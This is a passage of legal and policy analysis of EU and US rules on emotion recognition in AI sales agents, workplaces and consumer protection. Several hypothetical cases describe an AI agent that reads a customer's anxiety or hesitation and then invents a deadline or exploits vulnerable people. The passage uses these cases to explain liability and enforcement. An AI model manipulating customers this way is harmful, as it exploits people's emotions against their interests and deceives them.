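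The European Commission reads the definition broadly, to include gait, eye movements, heartbeats and brain activity as well as faces and voices. The definition would therefore cover the chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size if a company sold it, because its prompt instructed the model to infer the person's state.

The most important exclusion is text, because a system that infers emotion from the content of what someone writes uses no biometric data. But typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, so software that uses it to infer a customer's frustration is emotion recognition even if it doesn't analyse the words. Speech transcripts are less clear, but a voice agent that transcribed a call and analysed only the words would probably fall outside the definition.

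The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, so cars can be fitted with systems that detect a sleepy driver. The boundary between physical and emotional states is blurred, however, as the European Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, yet treats software for detecting burnout or depression among employees as banned.

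Finally, detecting an obvious expression does not by itself count as emotion recognition under the Act. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but software that concludes they are happy is inferring an emotion. Doors that open when an employee smiles, like those in Canon's Beijing office, would fall outside the definition if the system only detected the smile, as would a persuasive agent that only copied its listeners' head movements. Relabelling the output does not exempt a system, since the Commission counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

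The word "intentions" partly settles whether the Act covers a system that only predicts what a person will do. Software that predicts from a customer's face that she is about to refuse an offer seems to infer an intention. It is less clear whether the Act covers a system trained on sales that chooses its next sentence directly from facial measurements. Its provider could argue that it infers neither an emotion nor an intention. A regulator could answer that choosing the sentence most likely to work requires an estimate of what the customer will do, even if nobody can find that estimate inside the model. The regulator's argument fits the Commission's broad reading better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

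### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) bans companies from selling or using AI to infer a person's emotions in the workplace or in education, unless the system is used for medical or safety reasons. The recitals, which give the reasons for the Act's rules, cite the weak science behind these systems, the risk of discrimination, and an imbalance of power in which an employee or student can rarely refuse.

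The European Commission interprets both places widely. A workplace can be a car, a video meeting or a temporary site, and the ban protects job applicants, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. Education includes vocational and online courses at any age, and admission tests. Its examples show where it draws the line:

| Banned | Not banned under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
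| A call centre tracks employees' anger by voice | It tracks customers' anger by voice |
| A supermarket's cameras track employees' happiness | They look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, with safeguards and without tracking employees |
| A school requires a language app that reads emotions | Someone uses the same app outside any school |
| Online exam software detects anxiety | It tracks only where the student is looking |

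Some of these distinctions are clearer in the Commission's guidelines than in the Act. The ban protects "a natural person" in the area of the workplace and does not mention employees, so a court could extend it to customers on a shop floor. However, the stated concern about unequal power makes the Commission's narrower reading more likely to prevail.

The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, provided that the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect assessment or promotion. This may be sensible, but the Act lists only medical and safety exceptions, so an employer that uses the training exception is relying on non-binding advice.

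The Commission's guidelines also go further than the Act's text. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Commission reads the two provisions together and concludes that the ban covers both emotions and intentions. An employer accused of predicting which staff intend to resign could argue that lawmakers left intentions out of the ban.

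The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic uses need a medical device with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does measuring wellbeing or job satisfaction. Safety means protecting life and health, so the exception does not cover preventing theft. An employer may monitor stress where a lapse would be dangerous, for example among people who handle hazardous chemicals, but may not reuse the data to judge their performance. Even then, the employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

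The Commission interprets the medical exception to include accessibility tools, such as those that help autistic people interpret colleagues' emotions or that assist blind or deaf people. EU countries may protect workers more strongly, and could even forbid medical uses of emotion recognition at work.

### Two bans on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative systems, whatever data they use. An authority has to establish several elements.

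The ban's first condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique influences people in a way they cannot consciously perceive, such as by flashing an image too quickly to notice, so a hidden camera is not subliminal in itself. What the agent does with the reading matters more. An agent that detects anxiety and invents a deadline is using deception. If it explains the refund terms more slowly, it is probably only persuading, and the European Commission places lawful persuasion outside the ban.

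The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Under the Act, this means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A small nudge towards a purchase that the customer still understands would not meet this standard.

That link to a different decision is hard to prove for any one customer. Suppose a false deadline raised purchases by anxious customers from 8% to 16%, as comfort did in the invented example at the start. At least half of the anxious customers who bought after hearing the deadline would not have bought otherwise, since (16 − 8) / 16 = 0.5, but nobody could tell which ones. An authority would need data on groups of customers, and the best data would come from the operator's own A/B tests. The same tests that would show a buyer of emotion sensing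 that it works could therefore help a regulator prove a violation.

The last element is significant harm, which must have occurred or be reasonably likely. The recitals mention serious effects on physical or psychological health or on finances, and add that harm can build up over time. They do not require intent to cause harm. The Act sets no monetary threshold, so it is unclear how much a customer would have to lose. If an agent used anxiety readings to get an extra €30 from each of a million customers, the operator would gain €30 million although no single customer had suffered much. Because the Act also refers to harm to groups, a regulator could argue that these losses should be added together, but that argument is untested.

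Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. A toy that detects a child's loneliness and uses it to sell subscriptions could count as exploiting a vulnerability, as could an agent that looks for signs of panic in someone with heavy debts before offering another loan.

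Real-time sensing is best suited to detecting vulnerabilities that last a few minutes. An adult who is frightened by a medical bill or has just argued with a partner may be easy to influence, but Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, not a passing mood. Exploiting such a mood is illegal under the Act only if the case meets the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

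### Duties for high-risk systems

An emotion recognition system that the Act does not ban is normally high-risk under Annex III. A high-risk system is allowed, but its provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and supervise the system's use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this category to several products from the earlier sections. Software that detects emotion in call-centre customers' voices is high-risk, whether the company uses it to measure satisfaction or to transfer angry callers to a person. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate is also high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result. In *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a German news report on the draft,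 heise online expects the wearables industry to debate this example. The draft does not list language-based AI companions as such, but they can be high-risk if they read emotion from voice or video calls.

Two other parts of the draft would make the category harder to avoid. Under the first, software that tells a salesperson how a customer feels has the same status as an AI agent that acts on the reading without a human involved. Under the second, the European Commission would assess components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system. A developer who connects one company's expression scores to another company's language model could not describe them as a harmless measuring tool and an ordinary chatbot.

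The Act exempts Annex III systems from its high-risk classification if they pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Scoring an identifiable customer's emotions is usually profiling, so few sales tools would qualify.

The provider's intended purpose also matters. A general-purpose model that can describe a face is not necessarily an emotion recognition system. A shop that instructs such a model to monitor its customers' moods gives it a high-risk purpose and can take on the duties of a provider.

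High-risk status would probably improve documentation more than it would limit persuasion. Providers must achieve a suitable level of accuracy and state how they measured it, but the Act does not specify whether to judge accuracy against the speaker's self-report or a listener's opinion. A voice model could therefore score well on its declared measure and still fail to detect how excited speakers feel. A system that detects people's emotions accurately would meet the accuracy requirement more easily, but it might also be better at manipulating them.

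### The duty to inform

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, that it is operating. According to the European Commission, the rule is needed because people increasingly encounter such systems without knowing it. The requirement does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

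The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the AI Act does not require the deployer to say why it uses the system, though data protection law does. A pop-up before a computer game could simply say that the game records the player's face and captures emotions. The notice can be text, an icon or a spoken announcement, as long as it is clear, accessible and given no later than the first exposure.

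The duty to inform people also applies when recordings are analysed after a conversation has ended. Budapest Bank, which scored its calls overnight, would now have to inform callers under the AI Act as well as the GDPR, but doing so would not make its analysis lawful.

Article 50(3) gives people no right to turn off the analysis. A customer who objects may have to leave the conversation or rely on data protection law. The deployer also does not have to reveal how the agent changes its behavior after a reading, which might be more useful to know. The experiment with heart rate and pupil size gave weak evidence that a notice alone does little to reduce an agent's influence.

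### What applies in December 2026

The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems, which include emotion recognition. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that EU countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

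| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on workplace emotion recognition and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | Yes | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | No | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is either a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extends the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million (3% of turnover) for failing to inform customers, but up to €35 million for monitoring its employees' emotions.

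Some products may never have to meet the high-risk duties, because systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under them only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council apply this grace period to a whole type and model, so a provider that sells one unit in time can keep selling identical units later. The grace period does not affect the bans, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of voice agents change their software often, which should limit how long many of them benefit, but they still have a reason to get products onto the market before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

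The grace period's wording covers the whole Regulation except the bans, so an operator could argue that an older emotion recognition system is also exempt from the duty to inform. The European Commission says the duty applies from 2 August 2026, and exempting every older product would defeat much of its purpose. Operators would be unwise to rely on the argument, but only the Court of Justice could definitively reject it.

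The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems is also unfinished. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that a consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### One shopping assistant in three versions

Suppose a retailer in Lyon sells kitchens by video call. An AI assistant answers the customer's questions, the customer can type in a chat window, and a sales employee joins to agree the price.

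In the first version, the assistant reads the customer's face through the webcam and offers reassurance when it detects anxiety. This is emotion recognition, but the workplace ban does not apply because the European Commission excludes customer-facing commercial systems from it. The retailer must tell the customer that the system is operating and have a legal basis under the GDPR. The high-risk duties will take effect in December 2027 unless the grace period applies. If the assistant waited for signs of anxiety and then lied about a deadline to push an indebted customer into an unaffordable loan, it would probably break the manipulation bans.

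The second version receives only typed text. When the customer writes "I'm not sure we can afford this", it infers the same anxiety and offers the same reassurance. Under the Act, this is not emotion recognition, so the retailer does not have to disclose it. The provider must still ensure the customer knows the assistant is an AI, unless this is obvious, and the manipulation bans still apply. If a developer made the assistant infer hesitation from the customer's typing rhythm, it would become an emotion recognition system.

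The third version monitors the employee's voice on the same call and alerts a manager when he sounds impatient. The Act bans this, and better accuracy, a notice or the employee's consent would not make it legal.

| | Customer's face | Customer's typed words | Employee's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition system? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Banned in this use? | Only if it meets the conditions for harmful manipulation or exploitation | Only if it meets the same conditions | Yes |
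| Must the retailer disclose the emotion analysis under the AI Act? | Yes | No | Disclosure would not make it legal |
| High-risk duties? | From December 2027, with a grace period | No | None, since the retailer may not use it |

The Act treats employees and customers differently because lawmakers saw a lasting imbalance of power between employer and employee, not because of what the software can detect. An employee who leaves the call may lose his job, while the customer can buy a kitchen elsewhere. If the third version analysed the customer's voice instead of the employee's, the same analysis of pitch and volume would be permitted.

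That reasoning fits a kitchen shop better than a bank's helpline or a metro platform, which people cannot easily avoid. Customers are also the people a sales agent is trying to persuade. The Act protects employees from surveillance by their employers, but for customers it mostly requires only that they be notified.

Companies that analyse customers' emotions must also keep their employees out of the data. A retailer that filmed a customer and an employee in one frame would need to make sure that the software scored only the customer's face. The European Commission accepts that some systems cannot avoid capturing workers, such as those that detect aggression in a stadium where security staff are present. Deployers must then take precautions and make sure that the workers face no negative consequences. Capturing employees is easier to avoid on a sales call, where each speaker usually has a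 separate microphone.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover text because they regulate a source of information, the body, and not the feedback loop that Rosenberg describes. The recitals explain the duty to inform as protection against intrusion into privacy, and reading someone's face without their knowledge does feel more intrusive than reading a message they chose to send. But this is an odd distinction to make for persuasion, since chatbots can infer feelings and change opinions using text alone. The retailer could avoid the rules by removing the camera, and might lose very little persuasive power.

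### Should the ban be wider?

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition. That year, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring people's emotions, with exceptions for certain health and research uses. Digital rights groups such as Access Now also campaigned for a wider ban. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, but the final Act kept only the workplace and education bans.

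Supporters of a wider ban can cite the doubts about the science in the Act's own recitals. A scowl is no easier to interpret in a shop than in an office, so if the science is too weak for an office, it is too weak for a shop. Those doubts alone therefore cannot justify the ban's limits, which have to be justified by the argument from unequal power.

Their other argument is that emotion sensing could make manipulation more effective. This is compatible with the claim that emotion sensing does not work, because a system trained on sales can benefit from readings even when their labels are wrong. One product could therefore both misjudge people's feelings and exploit them. The argument's weakness is that no published experiment has shown that real-time readings of a customer's face or voice increase an agent's influence.

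The European Commission lists uses of emotion sensing in healthcare, such as detecting depression and preventing suicide, besides the accessibility tools it allows at work. A ban might also stop people from using products they have chosen, such as a watch that warns of rising stress or a game that becomes easier when the player looks frustrated.

The health argument counts only against a ban without exceptions, which the data protection authorities did not ask for. Products that people choose to use are harder to exempt. If lawmakers copied the workplace exceptions into a general ban, the stress-detecting watch would be illegal unless it qualified as a medical device, because the Commission excludes general wellbeing from those exceptions. Accuracy matters for helpful uses too, since a blind person who relies on software to describe a colleague's mood may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

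A narrower option would be to ban emotion recognition only where a company uses it to sell. This would leave medical tools and private watches alone, and vendors have published little evidence that customers would lose anything of value. A better objection is that the ban would offer limited protection, because the text version of the shopping assistant would remain legal. When lawmakers reopened Article 5 in 2026, they added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the rule on emotions unchanged. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the new bans took effect on 2 December.

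### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act for emotion recognition. Authorities may be investigating without having said so publicly, and the duty to inform customers has applied for only four months.

National authorities handle most cases. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes enforcement of the bans as highly fragmented. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says each ban requires a case-by-case assessment. Until the Court of Justice rules, a retailer operating in several countries may therefore get different answers about whether the same assistant is banned.

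The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Omnibus also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. If the developer of a large chatbot added emotion recognition to it, the AI Office would normally handle the case, and could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refused to cooperate. A national authority would still supervise an unrelated retailer that used the same chatbot to read its customers' faces.

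## What consumer protection law covers in the EU and the United States

Consumer protection law governs how a seller treats a customer, whether or not the seller uses a sensor. It can therefore cover practices that the AI Act does not, such as a text chatbot that exploits a customer's worries. It also does not require significant harm, as the AI Act's ban on manipulation does. Neither the EU nor the United States has a consumer law specifically for emotion sensing in sales, so regulators have to apply older, broader rules.

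### The EU's rules on unfair selling

The main EU law is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It covers advertising, sales and what traders do after a sale. It applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush the customer. An authority has to assess any other practice case by case.

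A practice is misleading if it gives false information, presents true information deceptively or leaves out something the customer needs to know. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the customer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the customer, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. In both cases, the practice must also be likely to lead the customer to a decision they would not have made otherwise.

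A general clause prohibits practices that fit neither description if they fall short of "professional diligence" and are likely to materially distort customers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith.

Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They instead consider the average member of an identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, the group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this.

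That fits a toy advertisement aimed at children better than an agent that changes its pitch for each caller. The European Commission tried to close this gap with guidance published in December 2021. According to the law firm Wiggin (2022), the Commission warns about "personalised persuasion practices", which traders build from behavioural data and constant testing, often without the customer's full knowledge. The Commission considers that using information about people's vulnerabilities can amount to undue influence. In one example, a trader detects that events in a teenager's life have left them in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements.

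Under the guidance, vulnerability can also depend on a person's situation, and an authority can judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the single person who received it. This approach would suit emotion sensing well. But Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* notes that the guidance is not binding and that a court could keep to the Directive's categories of vulnerability.

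### Cognitive bias and the average consumer

The Court of Justice considered a related issue in Compass Banca (14 November 2024). The Italian lender had offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. Customers signed both contracts with no time for reflection in between, and might have thought they needed the policy to get the loan. The court called this way of presenting the offers "framing". *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) points out that the term usually refers to a cognitive bias, not a sales practice.

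Critics had long complained that the law's average consumer is more rational than any real one. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the court held that even a reasonably well-informed person's decisions may be impaired, and that an authority may take cognitive biases into account. However, a risk of bias alone does not show that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Offering the two products together was therefore not aggressive in itself, and the authority would have to show the offer's effect in the circumstances. If it established that a practice was unfair, it could require a pause between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

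Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling a "cautious update". The ruling helps a regulator who argues that ordinary, sensible people buy hastily under time pressure, but it helps much less if the agent found one unusually suggestible customer. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, highlights the court's remark that a practice is not prohibited if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer.

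A trader whose agent pressures only people who respond to pressure could try to use that remark as a defence. But the Directive's general clause judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer "whom it reaches". If only hesitant callers hear about a deadline, an authority can argue that the relevant person is the average hesitant caller.

### A hesitant voice and a deadline

Suppose a phone company's voice agent offers a two-year contract for €30 a month. The customer pauses, then says, "I suppose so." Software classifies the voice as hesitant, and the agent replies that the price is available only today.

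The case is easy if the company invented the deadline. The annex bans the claim, so the authority has to prove only that it was false and that the company used it to get an immediate decision. The authority doesn't have to show that the software existed, that the customer was vulnerable or that anyone signed. If a tester calls back the next day and hears the same price, the authority has most of the evidence. It can also require the company to provide evidence for the claim, and treat the claim as false if the company doesn't. OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* lists false urgency among the common tactics on commercial websites, so regulators know the tactic well.

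Now suppose that the discount really does end tonight, but the agent mentions this only to people who sound hesitant. Each part of the Directive has to do more work:

| What an authority would have to prove | How strong the case is | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | Weak, because the deadline is real | Recordings of calls |
| A misleading omission | Arguable, if customers needed to know that the agent was reacting to their voices | The notice given to callers |
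| Undue influence | Difficult, because a true remark may be only mild pressure | The agent's instructions and logs |
| A breach of professional diligence | Plausible, if the company designed the agent to exploit hesitation | Design documents |
| A likely change in the customer's decision | Depends on the data | The company's own A/B tests |

The third row is the hardest because the customer can hang up, so it seems odd to say the company has a position of power. An authority could answer that the company has information about the customer that the customer doesn't know it has, and uses it at the moment of decision. The Directive counts it as a sign of undue influence if a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A pause over €30 a month hardly meets that test, but sobbing after a bereavement would, and an agent that recognised it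 and kept trying to persuade the customer would face much greater legal risk.

The company might claim that it was not aware of anyone's state because only software processed the readings. That seems a poor defence for a business that installed the software to act on them. It might also argue that an ordinary salesperson mentions a deadline when a customer wavers. This is true and hard to answer, because professional diligence depends partly on honest market practice and shops have long done this. A court would have to decide whether doing it automatically, on every call and without the customer's knowledge, makes it a different practice.

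Outsiders could show fairly cheaply that the agent reacts to voices. A consumer group could play it the same words in a confident and a hesitant tone and count how often the deadline comes up. If it came up in 60% of the hesitant calls and 20% of the confident ones, the group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.4² ≈ 20

calls of each kind. If the figures were 25% and 20%, it would need about 1,090 of each. Test calls would probably miss an agent that had spent months learning one customer's habits, because testers are strangers to it.

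They also show only what the agent does, while the Directive's test depends on its likely effect on customers. An authority needs some reason to think that such a remark changes decisions, but it does not need to prove that a particular person signed because of it. In cross-border cases, national authorities can demand internal data and make test purchases under a cover identity. A consumer group or a single customer usually lacks that internal data.

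### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital selling.

Article 10 matters most for emotion sensing. It would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but only for online platforms and with large exceptions. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence. The authority would still have to show that the agent was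 likely to manipulate people. A company might also dispute whether a phone call with a voice agent is an "online interface".

Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the list of banned practices would grow to 62, ten of them deceptive designs known as dark patterns. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, mentions creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Telling only hesitant callers about a real deadline does not obviously match either example. The Commission could add further designs without new legislation.

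The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can all change how someone responds to commercial pressure. It is uncertain whether an evening of loneliness would be grave enough to meet the new definition.

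In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred an option that included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which would have covered an advertisement timed to a bad mood. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 instead bans personalised advertisements only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data such as health information. As under the GDPR, most mood readings would probably not count as sensitive.

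Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers. It too would apply only if the trader knows of the vulnerability with reasonable certainty, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out. A shop without a sensor could therefore plead ignorance more easily than one whose sensor had detected a customer's distress. The second shop's best defence would be that its sensor is too unreliable to provide reasonable certainty, though it may be reluctant to admit this publicly.

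Consumer groups got part of what they had asked for. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, called for a general ban on dark patterns, and Article 10 comes close to one. BEUC also wanted companies to disable addictive design by default. The Commission instead chose to let users switch off features such as autoplay and some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, reports that it did so partly to avoid disrupting business models, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. A switch for emotion sensing would have the same weakness if companies made it tedious to find.

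Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies took the opposite view during the public consultation, a year before the proposal. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, describes industry as united in arguing that existing EU law already deals with these harms.

The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the 2005 Directive still applies. The new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so even if lawmakers finished by the end of 2027, customers could not rely on the rules before late 2028. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in large cross-border cases. National authorities would keep the current system for coordinated cases, in which the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

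### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it, and customers cannot sue under it. Most states have similar laws, many of which let customers sue.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choice. The phone company's invented deadline plainly qualifies. If the agent made the claim in a telemarketing call, the company could also have broken the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which carries financial penalties for each violation. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone.

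A challenge to the true deadline would have to rely on the unfairness test, which has been in the statute since 1994. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

A customer who signs a contract at a real discount may have suffered no injury. If customers regularly regretted such contracts and could not leave them, the FTC could count their financial losses as injury. Under its 1980 policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but emotional distress alone is not normally enough. Small losses spread over many customers would therefore be easier to pursue under this policy than under the AI Act's ban.

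The sharpest dispute would be over whether consumers could reasonably avoid the harm. The company would say that anyone can decline an offer or hang up. The FTC could reply that people cannot take precautions against an analysis they do not know about. That reply works less well when the company discloses the sensing, so a clear notice could weaken the FTC's case even if it did little to reduce the agent's influence.

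### The FTC's statement on biometric information

In May 2023 the FTC published a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to biometric information, which it defines as data that describe the physical, biological or behavioural traits of an identified or identifiable person's body. The statement also covers technology that is not used for identification, such as systems that purportedly determine someone's personality or demeanour. The definition would include voice data analysed from a customer whose name is on the account.

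The statement warns companies against unsupported claims about accuracy. It also warns that collecting biometric information secretly or in ways people would not expect may be unfair in itself, and that using a system without first assessing foreseeable harms may be too. The warning about secret collection would apply to an emotion-sensing agent that gave no notice, even without evidence that the agent increased sales.

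The FTC does not appear to have withdrawn the statement, but three Democratic commissioners adopted it and the agency's leadership has since changed. A policy statement creates no new law, so withdrawing it would not change Section 5. The statement's practical value depends on whether the current commissioners want to bring such cases.

### Illinois and the question of identity

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known biometric privacy law in the United States because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator. It requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a "biometric identifier". A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection of the same identifier from one person by the same method counts as one violation.

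The biometric identifiers covered by Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act include voiceprints and scans of face geometry, but the law does not mention emotions. Software that maps someone's eyebrows to detect a scowl may be scanning face geometry, even if it deletes the map a second later and never identifies the person. Courts have disagreed about whether the law covers such scans. In 2024, a federal judge in Illinois let job applicants continue a suit against HireVue, which had analysed their faces in video interviews, without requiring that the scans be used to identify them. The same year, a federal appeals court in California held that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone.

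On the second reading, the law might not cover an advertising screen that scores the moods of anonymous passers-by. It would be more likely to cover a sales agent, which often has the customer's name and may store the measurements with the account. The company could argue that a measure of pitch or pausing is not a voiceprint, because many people share the same pitch. The law also exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy rules, so it would probably not apply to an American bank that did what Budapest Bank did.

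### State laws that reach emotion sensing

Several state measures that took effect in 2025 or 2026 either name emotion detection or have wording wide enough to include it:

| Measure | Connection to emotion sensing | What it does | Why it may miss a sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Defines emotion recognition in text, voice, video and bodily signals | Requires reminders that the companion is not human, and a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts | Exempts systems used solely for customer service |
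| Illinois's law on AI in therapy | Bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect emotions or mental states | Keeps therapeutic decisions with humans | Covers only therapy |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | Covers whatever a user enters | Restricts the use of that input to choose or tailor advertisements | Covers only mental health chatbots |
| New York's algorithmic pricing law | Covers any data linked to a person or device, with some exceptions | Requires a notice that an algorithm used personal data to set the price | Covers the price and not the argument |
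| California's privacy regulations | Name technology for emotion recognition | Require a risk assessment before a business trains certain systems on personal information | Do not restrict what the agent says |

New York's companion law, unlike the EU AI Act, includes emotion inferred from typed words, but only to define what a companion is. It does not restrict the detection. Utah's law comes closest to regulating Rosenberg's feedback loop, because it limits how a chatbot's operator can use what a person discloses to sell to them. If someone tells a chatbot covered by the law that they cannot sleep, the operator generally may not use this to decide to show them an advertisement for sleeping pills.

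In a New York version of the phone company example, the state's pricing law would apply if the agent offered a hesitant caller €25 instead of €30 and an algorithm had used the caller's voice data to set that price. The law would not apply if the price stayed the same and only the deadline speech changed.

A much older section of California's Penal Code could also apply to some voice software. It prohibits using a person's "voice stress patterns" to determine whether they are telling the truth, unless they have agreed in writing. An agent might violate it by using vocal stress to judge whether a customer was lying about a competitor's lower price, but probably wouldn't by only detecting hesitation.

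### Two different wrongs

A company can mislead buyers by selling an emotion sensor that does not do what it claims, or harm its customers by using a working sensor against them. The two wrongs require almost opposite evidence, since the first depends on showing that the sensor fails and the second on showing that it works.

When an emotion sensor fails, the business that bought it is often the first to be harmed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already challenged claims about how well other AI products work. In December 2024 it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition as free of racial and gender bias. The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for this. In April 2025, under new leadership, the FTC acted against Workado, which had claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC cited independent tests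 that found 53% accuracy.

A similar case against the vendor of an emotion sensor would depend on what the vendor had promised. If it advertised that its voice model could detect how customers feel, poor agreement with speakers' own reports, as in the tests on MuSE, would be strong evidence of deception. The vendor could avoid this problem by claiming only to measure how speakers sound.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects only consumers, such as someone who bought a mood-sensing watch for private use. A call centre that bought a useless emotion sensor would have to rely on contract law or on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

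When an operator uses an emotion sensor against its customers, the sensor's accuracy is no defence and may make matters worse. The regulator needs evidence of what the operator did with the readings and what happened to the customers. An operator accused of manipulation might argue that its sensor is worthless, but this would contradict the vendor's claims if the vendor had promised higher sales. The argument also might not help, because mislabelled readings can still be useful for selling.

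### Whether general rules are enough

The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. General rules apply however a company gets its information, so it cannot escape them by inferring emotions from text instead of video. Esposito and Ferreira, in *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice*, argue that the 2005 Directive already prohibits interfaces that use big data and people's behavioural traits to keep them online longer. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that keeps a lonely user talking by using a tone it has learned is effective. A special law for emotion sensing could also become outdated quickly, or encourage companies to use methods its definitions don't cover.

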